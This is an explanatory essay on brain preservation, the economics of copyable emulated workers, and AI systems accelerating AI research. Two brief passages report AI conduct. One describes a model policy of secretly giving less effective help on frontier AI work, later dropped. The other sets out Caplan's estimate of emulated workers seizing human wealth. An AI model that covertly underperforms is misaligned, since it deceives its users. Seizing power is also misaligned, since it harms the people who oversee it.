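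Some advocates would prefer to replace the brain piece by piece with artificial parts, so that there are never two candidates for being the original person. Carboncopies' *Your Questions are Welcome!* lists this as one of two main routes, the other being to slice and scan a preserved brain. A 2015 paper on Carboncopies' *Media* page argues that the two are metaphysically equivalent and that nobody should favour the gradual one. Even if they are equivalent, both might fail to preserve the person.

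People who sign up for preservation disagree about this too. Fight Aging!'s *A Copy of the Self* (2016) reports that some supporters of cryonics (preserving people at very low temperatures after death) would be satisfied with a running copy, while others want their original bodies repaired. The preservation company Nectome lets clients rule out uploading, or ask the company to wait until 1,000 people have tried uploading and liked it. Those 1,000 reports would do little to settle whether the original people had survived, because an emulation that wasn't the original person would still remember being that person and would say that the procedure had worked.

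### Carboncopies and the preservers

Survival seems to be only part of what Randal Koene wants from uploading. Koene, a neuroscientist, proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000 and co-founded the organization Carboncopies in 2010. Carboncopies wants emulation as soon as possible, to improve the odds that "generations alive today can benefit". Koene told Vice that a novel about immortal citizens had impressed him at 13, when running out of time was what frustrated him most. But when asked for his primary reason for wanting to upload, he talked about adaptability and keeping up with AI or any other minds that humans may have to compete with.

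The foundation relies on volunteers. At the end of 2025 it had nearly 100 team members and was preparing a "Brain Emulation Challenge", in which researchers try to reconstruct artificial brains whose workings the organisers already know.

The Brain Preservation Foundation works on preserving brains, the step before emulation. Its co-founder, the neuroscientist Ken Hayworth, was interested in preserving people but thought that cryonics companies were selling an unproven service. He offered prizes for preserving the synapses of a whole mammal brain. Aurelia Song, then a computer scientist at a cryobiology company, won them with a rabbit brain in 2016 and a pig brain in 2018, using the method that the survey later asked about. In *BPF Video Series Episode 1 of 8*, recorded after the second prize, the foundation said it would support services for the public only once scientists had validated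 that preserved brains contain useful information such as memories.

Song had already co-founded Nectome to sell the procedure. In 2018 the company joined the start-up programme Y Combinator and advertised a way to "back up your mind". According to Fortune (2018), 25 people had signed up for $10,000 each. One was Sam Altman, then Y Combinator's president and now head of OpenAI. "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud," he said, in a remark that Fortune's *Brainstorm Health Daily* (2018) reprinted. The founders described the process as "100 percent fatal" because they planned to start it while terminally ill customers were still alive.

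Nectome drew harsh criticism, and the MIT Media Lab ended its contract with the company within weeks (Korosec, 2018, *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup*). In a statement quoted by Startups Magazine, MIT said that nobody knew whether any method preserved all the biomolecules involved in memory, or whether recreating a person's consciousness was possible. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *Time Traveling Refugees* that Nectome had no idea how to bring anyone back and had left that to future generations. He suggested that customers insist on having a rabbit preserved alongside them for their rescuers to practise on.

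### Nectome in 2026

Nectome returned to the public in March 2026 with a different offer. Its *Less Dead* explains that the company now begins preservation only after legal death and takes no position on whether revival will involve uploading or biological repair. Nectome found that preservation must start within 12 minutes of death, so the company can't respond to emergencies. A terminally ill client would travel to Oregon, where doctors can legally prescribe life-ending drugs, and take them with the team waiting next door. Once a nurse had pronounced the client dead, the team would open the chest, wash out the blood through the heart's arteries, and pump in fixative and antifreeze. After an ordinary funeral, the body would go into storage at −32°C.

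In *Nectome*, the AI safety researcher Max Harms gives an unusually detailed account of the company as a sympathetic customer. He visited in March and bought two $20,000 cards that give a growing discount on the full price of $250,000. Nectome had not yet preserved a human client, and its first commercial sale was for preserving a dog. It had tested its method on healthy young pigs, whereas a client might first take lethal drugs and spend perhaps 50 minutes dying from them. Harms estimated a 45% chance that full preservation would prove impossible in at least a quarter of human cases.

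Harms also estimated that Nectome was spending at least $1 million a year and had begun 2026 with about $750,000. A group of investors had recently withdrawn. Its cheaper neighbour, Sparks Brain Preservation, had preserved 21 people, while the two largest cryonics organisations, Alcor and the Cryonics Institute, had preserved about 250 each in roughly half a century. The idea still attracts some public interest. Rowlands (2026), in *The Brits Paying To Be Frozen After Death*, recommends a report from a training camp for British cryonics customers.

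### Is it fear of death?

In *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, Linssen and Lemmens (2016) attribute uploading's appeal to the fear of death. Drawing on the anthropologist Ernest Becker, they argue that people can't bear to think much about their own death, so they cope by attaching themselves to something that will outlast them, like a religion or a body of work. Uploading is unusual among these strategies because it is meant to abolish death literally. They doubt that it would fully cure the fear, since an upload could still cease to exist and would still need some kind of body, which people associate with dying.

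Fear of death may well be part of the motive, but it can't be the whole explanation, because most people fear death to some degree and Harms estimates that fewer than 50 people a year choose cryonic preservation. Those few may be more afraid than most, or they may accept the pattern argument and have the money.

Psychologists could test whether fear of death draws people to these projects by measuring it among Nectome's customers and Carboncopies' volunteers, and comparing them with people of similar age, wealth and philosophical views who know about preservation and have not signed up. They could also remind a randomly chosen half of a group of potential donors of their own death, and the other half of something unpleasant but harmless, such as dental pain. If the first half gave more to emulation research, that would be evidence that fear of death affects behavior. A rush of sign-ups after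 cancer diagnoses would be weaker evidence, because a calm person who wanted preservation would also arrange it then.

The builders' own statements are ambiguous. Song hopes that people will start 1,000-year projects and live to see the results, which sounds more like a desire to live than a fear of death. Harms describes one inner part that cares about nobody else and another that doubts AI will change much: "These parts of me quiet down when I have solid plans in place." That is close to the relief from anxiety that Linssen and Lemmens have in mind, but it is one person's introspection.

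### Who would pay to wake the dead?

A client who dies in 2030 may have to wait a century for an emulation, and by then everyone who loved them will be dead and unable to pay for it. Nectome therefore collects the money in advance. Its price includes a budget for revival and an endowment of about 100 times the annual cost of storage. Harms guesses the endowment will come to $30,000. A nonprofit would invest it, but the nonprofit did not yet exist when Harms visited.

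*Questioning assumptions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that even $200 might eventually pay for a revival if it earned compound interest for long enough and the procedure became as cheap as genome sequencing has. The result depends heavily on the rate of return. If Harms's $30,000 grew by 6% a year after inflation and storage costs, then by 2125, the survey's median date, it would be worth

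$$\$30{,}000 \times 1.06^{99} \approx \$9.6 \text{ million}$$

At 3% it would be worth only about $560,000. Mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, so even the larger sum would be enough only if mapping became about 900,000 times cheaper. The trust would also have to last a century despite lawsuits, taxes and bad managers.

Uploading still has to be invented, and Carboncopies guesses that developing it would cost several billion dollars. A client's fee pays for preservation and storage, so clients depend on others to fund the research. Preservation also makes the research less urgent for them, since a brain can stay in storage until uploading is developed. If Nectome reached 1,000 clients a year, Harms's estimated margin of $170,000 each would bring in $170 million a year before overheads, enough for a serious emulation programme if the company wanted one. Song expects thousands of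 clients a year within a few years, which Harms thinks is wildly optimistic.

Investors have been more generous to companies with a nearer-term product. A reader replied to Harms that Until Labs, which is trying to preserve and rewarm organs, had raised $58 million, although its long-term aim is to preserve whole people. People who want to survive may also fund AI, which could find cures while today's patients are still alive. Harms worries that a powerful person with a dying child might rush AI development for that reason, and hopes preservation would give such people a safer alternative.

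Somebody would have to pay to wake a stored mind and then keep paying for the computer it runs on. A rich client's trust might cover the running costs, and historians might sponsor a few other minds. The rest would probably have to work to pay for their own computers.

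## What would a copyable human worker be worth?

An emulation that worked to pay for its own computer would have to compete for jobs, but employers would find it unusually attractive because they could copy it. This gives people a commercial reason to build emulations even if uploading can't help anyone survive death. Mandelbaum notes in *Everything and More* that an emulation could succeed as a form of artificial intelligence without preserving anybody's identity.

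In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) worked out what copyable workers would do to wages. Over the next two decades he developed the argument into a book, *The Age of Em* (an "em" is an emulation). Hanson assumed that computers would become powerful enough to run a brain well before anyone could program human-level intelligence from scratch, so the first machines able to do most human jobs would be copies of people.

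### One lawyer, many copies

Hanson imagines someone offering to pay for a copy of an uploaded contract lawyer. The lawyer would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would start with nothing. She might well agree if she thought the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether it could earn enough to cover some minimum standard of living. The copy could even start in debt, repaying a loan for its computer out of its wages.

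As long as contract lawyers earn more than that minimum, she has the same reason to agree to each further copy. Each one adds to the supply of lawyers and pushes the wage down. Even if most uploads refused to be copied, a few willing ones could go on copying themselves until the wage reached the lowest that any of them would accept, unless someone stopped them. There would then be more contract lawyers than ever, and a large fraction of them would be copies of one person.

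Human wages don't normally collapse like this because a new lawyer takes decades to raise and train. A copy is ready to work as soon as a factory can supply the hardware. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for each type of job would fall to the sum of three costs:

$$w = h + \frac{T}{N} + m$$

$h$ is the hourly cost of renting and running the hardware, $T$ is the cost of training an em for the job, and $m$ is the extra amount needed to get two productive ems to compete for the work. Hanson divides the training cost by the number of trained copies. Here $N$ is instead the total number of hours those copies work, so that the result is an hourly wage.

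The following numbers are invented for illustration. A human lawyer earns $50 an hour, and an equally good emulation costs $5 an hour to run. One company has the only emulated lawyer, and for now it keeps everything the copies earn. If it runs 1,000 copies for 2,000 hours a year each, too few to affect the market wage, its profit before the costs of scanning and training is

$$1{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \times (\$50 - \$5) = \$90 \text{ million a year}$$

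Then other companies get emulated lawyers and copy them freely. Suppose training one costs $10 million, its 10,000 copies work 2,000 hours each before they need retraining, and $m$ is 50 cents. Training then adds 50 cents an hour, and the wage falls to $6.

| | Only human lawyers | First 1,000 copies | After free copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | $50 | $50 | $6.00 |
| Hourly running cost | – | $5 | $5.00 |
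| Training cost per hour | – | counted separately | $0.50 |
| Owner's hourly profit | – | $45 | $0.50 |

The first company would now need 90,000 copies to earn its old $90 million. Most of the commercial appeal of emulation therefore comes from being early or controlling the number of copies. Hanson expected some families of copies to keep their price up by centralising decisions about copying, much as software companies charge far more than an extra download costs them.

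### Who would gain?

The first sellers would gain, and so would anyone who owned computers, power stations or the land under them, because every new worker would need hardware, electricity and space. If factories couldn't meet the demand for hardware, hardware owners could charge more than $5 an hour and take much of the profit. Clients would get cheap contracts. The earliest uploads might also do very well by their own standards, since Hanson thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen could fill almost all jobs.

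Human lawyers would lose out, since few could live on $6 an hour. In *The behavioral economics of strong AI*, Eli Dourado accepts this part of the argument, in which anyone who owns no capital lives at subsistence. In *Brain emulation economies* (2015), Hanson expects most humans to retire and live comfortably on investments in the em economy, though this only works for people who have investments. In 1994 he advised readers to diversify their assets and look for ways to sell shares in their future wages before those wages fell. He also suggested that taxing uploads and giving the money to the people who lost out would be better than banning uploads. In a footnote, he concedes that if every copy counts as a person, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

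The copies themselves would be poor, but Hanson argues that they need not suffer hunger or sickness and that near-subsistence wages were normal for most of history. In a 2016 critique of the book for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan replies that nobody would comfort an American parent by saying that their child will be as poor as most people who ever lived.

### Why growth would speed up

Hanson's claim about growth rests on diminishing returns. An economy can build machines quickly, but it can't quickly produce skilled people to run them, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. A standard textbook equation shows the effect. If $g_Y$ is the growth rate of output, $g_A$ that of technology, $g_K$ that of capital and $g_L$ that of labour, then

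$$g_Y = g_A + \alpha g_K + (1-\alpha) g_L$$

where $\alpha$ is capital's share of income, often about a third. With technology and labour fixed, 10% more capital yields only about 3.3% more output. If factories can also turn out 10% more workers, output grows by the full 10%. The larger output can then pay for a further 10% of both, and growth need not slow until land or raw materials run short.

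How fast the economy could grow depends on how quickly factories can reproduce everything they use, including themselves. In the book, Hanson cites as evidence a 3D printer that could make about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in roughly five weeks. Hanson also extrapolates from history. *Brain emulation economies* reports that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years among farmers and every 15 years recently. Hanson uses a doubling time of one month for the em era.

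Running faster would also make an em more valuable. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that an em running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but no more memory. So an hour of its work costs about the same, or slightly less, and arrives in half the time. The extra speed is most useful for work that people have to do in sequence, such as designing a product, where adding designers doesn't help much.

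Caplan calls the monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". He argues that zoning, regulation and scarce natural resources slow real factories far more than printing speed does, and that humans would have to do any crucial job that ems did badly, which would limit that work to human speed. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the annual growth rate. Caplan seems right that we can't infer much about a whole economy from a printer's speed, because an economy also has to mine, ship and get permits. But he is disputing the size of the effect, and a doubled growth rate would still be worth a great deal to investors.

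The growth would also be unusual. When a reader asked what the ems would produce in such quantities, Hanson replied on Econlib that they would mostly produce what they need to subsist, such as computers, energy and cooling. Total output could therefore rise sharply while income per worker fell.

### Would the copies cooperate?

The company in the example above could keep everything its copies earned only if the law allowed it. If an emulation is property, its owner collects the $45. If it is a person, it can resign and sell its own labour, and whoever paid to create it may receive only the repayment of a loan with interest. A person would also have a claim to go on existing when the work ran out, and a minimum wage of $15 would keep its pay from falling any lower but leave work for fewer copies. Under free copying the profit is small whoever owns the worker, so legal status would affect investors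 most in the early years, when profits are largest.

Lawmakers would probably have to decide whether emulations deserve legal protection. In a discussion at Asimov Press, a reader asked whether an emulation good enough for useful experiments would be a mind owed the same protections as a biological human. The person who replied shared the intuition that it would be. An emulation good enough to practise law would have a stronger case. Owning uploads would pay an early investor best, but Hanson thought that treating them as property might be especially unwise, because enslaved and segregated groups tend to rebel, while groups that share a society's legal and financial institutions have reasons to preserve them.

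Copies might also not consent to their work. The lawyer in Hanson's example agrees to be copied, and her copy remembers agreeing, but it may change its mind after a month at subsistence wages. Other copies might be made without any agreement. Hanson warned that pirates who stole a single copy of an upload could make millions more and torture them into working as slaves. Torture would leave no physical marks on software, so inspectors might struggle to find it.

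Hanson thinks employers would rarely use pain to motivate emulations, because employers in advanced industries hardly ever use it now. Caplan answers that they don't use it because free workers would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and fear of execution motivated them powerfully. An emulation that can't leave its owner's computer is more like those scientists than like an ordinary employee, so Hanson's evidence from modern workplaces is weak unless emulations have a legal right to leave.

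The commercial case also needs workers who stay obedient. Caplan asks why employers would copy a typical human at all, when they could choose the most "robot-like" ones, humble workaholics with little personal life. That would be good for profits, though it undermines much of what Hanson infers about em society from the behaviour of ordinary people. If ems did keep ordinary human motives, Caplan sees a danger to their owners. He supposes that each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of seizing human wealth. Since fast ems would live through about a hundred generations in one human year, the chance of it happening within that year would be

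$$1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 39\%$$

This treats the risk in each generation as independent of what came before. That probably overstates the risk, because a legal system that had survived fifty generations would look fairly stable. Caplan himself expects selection for docility to prevent a revolt.

Choosing a docile person to scan may not be enough to get a docile worker. Hanson acknowledged in 1994 that uploads might go mad after a few hundred or thousand years of experience. The forum user djbinder raises a more immediate worry in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026). Drugs and small genetic differences noticeably alter personality, so an emulation with slightly wrong rules for how its synapses change could turn out "effectively drunk or insane". An employer could keep restarting the worker from an early backup, but each time the worker would forget its clients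 and everything it had learned on the job. When a reader suggested switching ems off after each task, Hanson cited such learning as a reason to keep them running.

### If ordinary AI does the work first

Hanson wrote in 1994 that the upload era would end once human-level AI ran on competitively priced hardware. Based on his nine years in AI research, he expected such AI to come after uploads, but he noted that many of his colleagues disagreed. Even his own example might already have faced competition from AI, since he wrote in another footnote that the computers of 1994 might have been good enough for a slow AI that dealt little with the physical world, "say an A.I. contract lawyer".

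Sandberg, the co-author of the 2008 roadmap, later tried to estimate when emulation would arrive. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, had a computer generate 100,000 possible futures. Each one drew at random the level of detail an emulation would need, a project budget between $1 million and $1 billion, the future price of computing, and the time required to develop the scanning and the neuroscience. Emulation arrives when the slowest of the three technologies is ready:

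$$T_{\text{WBE}} = \max(T_{\text{hardware}},\ T_{\text{scanning}},\ T_{\text{neuroscience}})$$

In Sandberg's model, if emulation arrives at all, the median date is 2064. Half of the dates fall between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% come before 2040. Sandberg warned that the model largely combines his own guesses.

The model also gives a rough idea of when emulations would become profitable. Sandberg estimated that they could compete with human workers at around $1 million each. In 56% of the scenarios, hardware was the last technology to arrive, and the first emulation cost between $1 million and $1 billion, too much for most jobs. If scanning or neuroscience came last, computers would already be cheap, and a company might be able to run thousands of emulations for $1 million. The sudden upheaval that Hanson described happens only in this second case.

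Sandberg's model leaves out competition from AI, which was hard to ignore by 2023. The Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) records that many people had recently moved their forecasts for AI earlier. At the workshop, Jacob Cannell argued that emulation is viable as a source of labour only if its total cost is no higher than that of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He called this the economic parity challenge. Cannell divided the cost of emulation into scanning, imaging and running, and compared imaging with the cost of training an AI, because a developer pays for either before selling any work.

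The up-front cost might be manageable. djbinder estimates that imaging a human brain would cost about $4 billion with an optimised set-up that nobody has yet built at that scale, compared with $8.6 trillion at recent prices per neuron. Spread over a million copies, $4 billion comes to $4,000 each.

Running the copies is the larger obstacle. djbinder calculates that one detailed emulation would need the memory of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. At $2 per chip per hour, they would cost $40,000 an hour, compared with about $200 for a senior human professional. The chips might run the emulation at up to five times human speed, which would cut the cost of an hour of its work to $8,000. The estimate is uncertain by at least a factor of two in either direction, but even $4,000 an hour would be far too expensive for almost any job.

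Computing will get cheaper, but that won't close the gap with AI, because AI runs on the same chips. djbinder estimates that the 20,000 chips could serve between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model at once. A better hope is compression, in which engineers train a smaller network to imitate the full emulation. One published estimate of the computing power behind human thought is hundreds of times lower than djbinder's figure for a detailed emulation. If running costs fell a thousandfold, an emulation would cost $40 an hour and could undercut the professional. It would still have to compete with AI not designed around the limits of a biological brain, and djbinder doubts that it ever could.

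AI already does some of the work, including coding and research at the companies that build it. A company trains such a model once and then runs as many copies as it has chips for. This is Hanson's business plan, except that it doesn't require scanning a brain. These models still need human direction, so they don't yet replace the whole worker, but emulation is much further behind. Schons guesses that the first human emulation might come in the late 2040s, give or take 20 to 50 years, and cost tens of billions of dollars. On djbinder's reading, even that emulation would be a generic brain whose synapses never change, so it couldn't learn a job.

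Emulation might keep a small market where the customer wants a particular person. A law firm might pay extra for copies of its most trusted partner. But ordinary AI is most likely to replace interchangeable workers like Hanson's million contract lawyers. Some people also think a copied human would be safer than an AI, which is a separate argument for building emulations.

### Where investors put their money

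The workshop where Cannell spoke ended with a vote on project proposals, with prizes of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. The second prize went to a team that wanted to emulate the simplest suitable set of neurons and check that a memory had survived. They estimated that the work would cost at least $550,000, so the prize covered only the writing of the plan.

Spending on the whole field is larger but still small. djbinder estimates that funding specifically for emulation is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, and refers to hundreds of billions going into AI. If we take $30 million and $300 billion as round figures, AI gets about 10,000 times as much.

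Neuroscience receives more funding than emulation does. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) gives a worldwide average of roughly $0.5 billion a year for basic neuroscience over the past two decades. That looks low, since funding for one American programme, the BRAIN Initiative, had grown to $680 million by 2023, before cuts reduced it to $321 million in fiscal 2025, according to The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers dream big amid shifts in leadership, funding*. On either figure, AI receives hundreds of times as much, and most of the neuroscience money supports research that would make sense even if nobody ever emulated a brain.

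Some investors may have compared the two technologies and chosen AI, but emulation was already short of money in 2008, when AI could do very little of a professional's work. Investors had other good reasons to stay away, including the long wait for a product and doubt over who would own it. Hanson's theory also doesn't predict much early investment, because he expected large investments once uploads could be productive workers, which hasn't happened yet.

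Price alone can't explain why emulation is neglected, however. The 2025 summary estimates that emulating an insect-sized brain would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, about 0.1% of a year's AI spending. AI companies could afford that as a side bet on copyable human workers. They haven't made that bet, which suggests they see little profit in emulation, or none that they could keep for themselves.

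Investors do seem to believe the other half of Hanson's argument, that labour a company can copy would be enormously valuable, and much of the money going into AI is a bet on that. The companies they fund also want to use such labour for their own research. Carboncopies instead pays for its emulation research by asking the public for tax-deductible donations.

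## Why would a company want AI that improves AI?

A company whose AI could improve AI would get more out of the chips it already has. Anthropic made this case to investors in November 2026, in a video promoting its initial public offering. In the transcript published by Willison (2026), co-founder Tom Brown describes two advantages in computing power. Anthropic can train and run its Claude models on four families of chips, and it keeps finding compute multipliers, research improvements that achieve the same result with a fraction of the computing power. Brown says competitors will find these hard to replicate, and he expects Claude to eventually discover them "entirely by itself".

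AI has already contributed to the first advantage. Brown says moving Claude to a new kind of chip used to take dozens of engineers months. In 2026, Mythos, a Claude model, got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help. A company that can switch suppliers this quickly can presumably bargain for better prices.

### What a multiplier is worth

Brown says that Anthropic focuses on effective compute, which is physical compute $P$ times all the multipliers its researchers have found:

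$$\text{effective compute} = P \times m_1 \times m_2 \times \cdots$$

Brown's example is a model that takes 100 units of compute to train. With a 4x multiplier, the company could train the same model with 25 units. Or it could use all 100 units to train a better model that would previously have needed 400. If its researchers then find a second improvement worth 2x, the two together are worth 8x.

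| Multipliers found | Units needed for the original model | Effective compute from 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 4x | 25 | 400 |
| 4x and 2x | 12.5 | 800 |

The value of the second multiplier depends on what the company wants. If it only wants to train the same model more cheaply, the first multiplier saves 75 units and the second saves 12.5, so the search soon stops being worthwhile. If it wants the strongest possible model, the first adds 300 units of effective compute and the second adds 400. Rapid self-improvement is therefore most attractive to companies that compete on how capable their models are.

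Researchers were finding multipliers long before AI could help much. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 over the following seven years, or about 2.5x a year. Two estimates that cover the whole training process are higher, at 3.5x and 10x a year. So a company can get multipliers without self-improving AI, but it might get them sooner with it.

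Rivals can copy an idea more easily than a data centre, so a multiplier gives a company an advantage only while its rivals don't have it. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Fable 5, would deliberately give less effective help with building frontier language models, without telling the user. Willison quotes its explanation that recent models could accelerate their own development. Anthropic expected the measure to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but dropped the policy after researchers objected. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard pointed out that Anthropic would still be using its own best model for frontier research. Whether its motive was caution or commercial advantage, Anthropic evidently thought the model would really help a competitor.

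### How much of the research AI already does

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code don't measure quality. The median respondent in its poll of research staff reported producing about four times as much with the AI model Mythos Preview as they would have without AI.

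Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to speed up some code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times faster, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The test is a small version of the search for multipliers, but Anthropic could not apply the 52x speedup to a real training run, because the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was.

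In a more open-ended experiment, a team of Claude agents worked on an AI safety problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of agent time, which cost about $18,000 in computing, or roughly $22 an hour. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

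Choosing what to do next is harder to automate. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, rated the suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestion was rated higher only about 20% of the time. Claude can therefore often improve on a researcher's mistakes, which is useful to a research team, but it is far from able to replace the team's leader.

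The figures from OpenAI are similar. By mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays, or eight-hour blocks of agent running time, for every day of human work. Before June the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. But running time doesn't measure the quality of the work. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, but OpenAI's supply of computing power had grown too, so the increase can't be attributed to the agents alone.

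OpenAI's spending may be better evidence of how much it values this help. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. A researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 a day, or $1.75 million a year. OpenAI's own cost is probably lower, but it could presumably have used some of that computing power to serve paying customers.

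Faster coding doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. Anthropic found that once Claude was writing most of the code, human review became a new bottleneck. If choosing directions and judging results takes a tenth of a project's time, then even if AI did everything else instantly, the project would go at most ten times faster.

Both companies chose which figures to publish. METR (2026) warns that AI's contributions to research are hard to weigh against human effort, and that reports of them are biased towards successes. Anthropic's account also came out in June, as the company was preparing to go public (Fortune, 2026). But Anthropic told investors much the same thing in its securities filing, which warns that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating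 loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The warning is in the risk section, where companies have good legal reasons to mention anything that might happen, so it isn't quite a forecast.

### When do the gains feed on themselves?

Brown told investors that the number of multipliers could grow "faster and faster". That will happen only if the help from better AI outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. To estimate whether it does, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite their condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three terms:

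$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot{A},R}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

As before, $A$ is the efficiency of AI algorithms and $C$ is what the AI can do. $R$ is research effort, which combines people, AI agents and the computing power for experiments. The first term is the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, since they estimate that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. A return of 1 means that research effort has to double every time efficiency doubles to keep efficiency growing at the same rate.

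The last term is how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve. They estimate it at 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, by about 4.5 points. The middle term is how much those extra points add to research effort. If 4.5 points are enough to double research effort, the process can keep up its pace without more staff or chips.

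Both cases in the table assume that staff and chips stay fixed, that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, and that doubling the effort doubles the speed of improvement. The 9% is Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate for recent models, and the 20% is invented.

| Extra research effort per index point | Total effort after efficiency doubles | Months taken by the first three doublings |
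|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.5 times as much | 12, 16, 22 |
| 20% | 2.3 times as much | 12, 11, 9 |

In the first case, each doubling takes longer than the last and progress gradually dies out, while in the second, each doubling arrives sooner. AI companies have been adding staff and chips very quickly, so their progress could stay fast even in the first case.

The middle term is the least certain of the three. The 9% comes from combining the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported with a 16-point rise in the index since early 2025, and assuming that AI gave them no help at the start. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey of technical workers, the reported gain was between 1.4x and 2x, and a 2025 METR study found that AI slowed experienced programmers. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing going to internal coding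 agents grew a hundredfold in six months. This suggests that the agents became much more useful, but it doesn't show by how much.

A company could measure the term more directly by giving randomly chosen teams a better model and comparing their results with those of teams that kept the old one. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both, which is an easy way to find out whether people or chips limit progress more.

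Acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose that training a model takes 100 units of compute, split evenly between two steps, and AI can improve only one of them. A 4x improvement cuts that step from 50 units to 12.5, so the total falls to 62.5. A second 4x improvement to the same step brings the total to about 53. Together, the two improvements make training only 1.9x more efficient, and further improvements to that step could not take the gain past 2x. Brown's multipliers would "stack" fully only if they applied to the whole training process. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

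Another possible limit is the computing power needed for experiments. Automated researchers might produce thousands of good ideas and then have to wait for chips to test them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four leading AI companies to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power. They found that it could do so quite easily in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments.

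Some algorithmic improvements may only work at large scale, so a company would have to buy more chips to benefit from them. That would explain why a company might spend heavily on chips and better algorithms at the same time. Even if self-improvement stalled after making training 1.9 times as efficient, the company would have cut its training costs by almost half.

### Startups that want to close the loop

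Some startups have made self-improvement their whole business. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who had worked on AI chip design at Google, founded Ricursive Intelligence and raised $300 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $4 billion. They want AI to design better chips, which would train better AI, which would design the next chips. Richard Socher, a former chief scientist at Salesforce, co-founded a separate company, Recursive Superintelligence, which aims to automate AI research and then other kinds of scientific discovery. Press reports put its early funding at $500 million or more. Mirendil, founded by former Anthropic researchers, also emphasises science, and early press reports said it was seeking about $175 million.

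Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that also justifies its work on national grounds, has shown on a small scale what such a loop might look like. In 2025 its researchers and colleagues at the University of British Columbia published the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code. The system tests each new version on programming problems and keeps the promising ones as starting points for further changes. The share of bugs it fixed in a standard test set rose from 20% to 50%. The underlying language model stayed the same, so the improvement came from the agent's changes to its tools and working methods.

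A startup has a particular incentive to look for multipliers because it can't match the large companies on chips. Under the formula for effective compute, a startup with a hundredth of Anthropic's chips would need a combined multiplier a hundred times as large as Anthropic's to match it. Its investors may be content with much less, since a larger company might pay a lot for even one good multiplier, or for the team that found it.

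### Is research the right work to automate?

In a 2025 essay for the research institute Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that most of the economic value of AI will come from automating ordinary work. They wrote that research and development accounts for a fairly small part of productivity growth, and that the economy spends far more on other kinds of labour. They also thought that research takes such varied skills that an AI able to do all of a researcher's job could do most other jobs too. If so, a company would not get a long period in which AI had automated research but little else. Erdil and Barnett had a commercial interest in being right, since they soon co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate ordinary work.

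Anthropic's revenue supports their account of where the money comes from. According to Rijo, as of September 2026 about 250 customers had each paid Anthropic at least $10 million over the previous year, and more than 1,900 had each paid over $1 million. Few of these customers can be building frontier AI.

But an AI company doesn't have to choose between the two. The models it sells for ordinary work come from its research, so an improvement that makes them cheaper or better can raise its profit from every customer. Research is also convenient to automate first. The company already has the code and the records of past experiments, its own staff can check the results, and it doesn't have to persuade a customer to reorganise an office.

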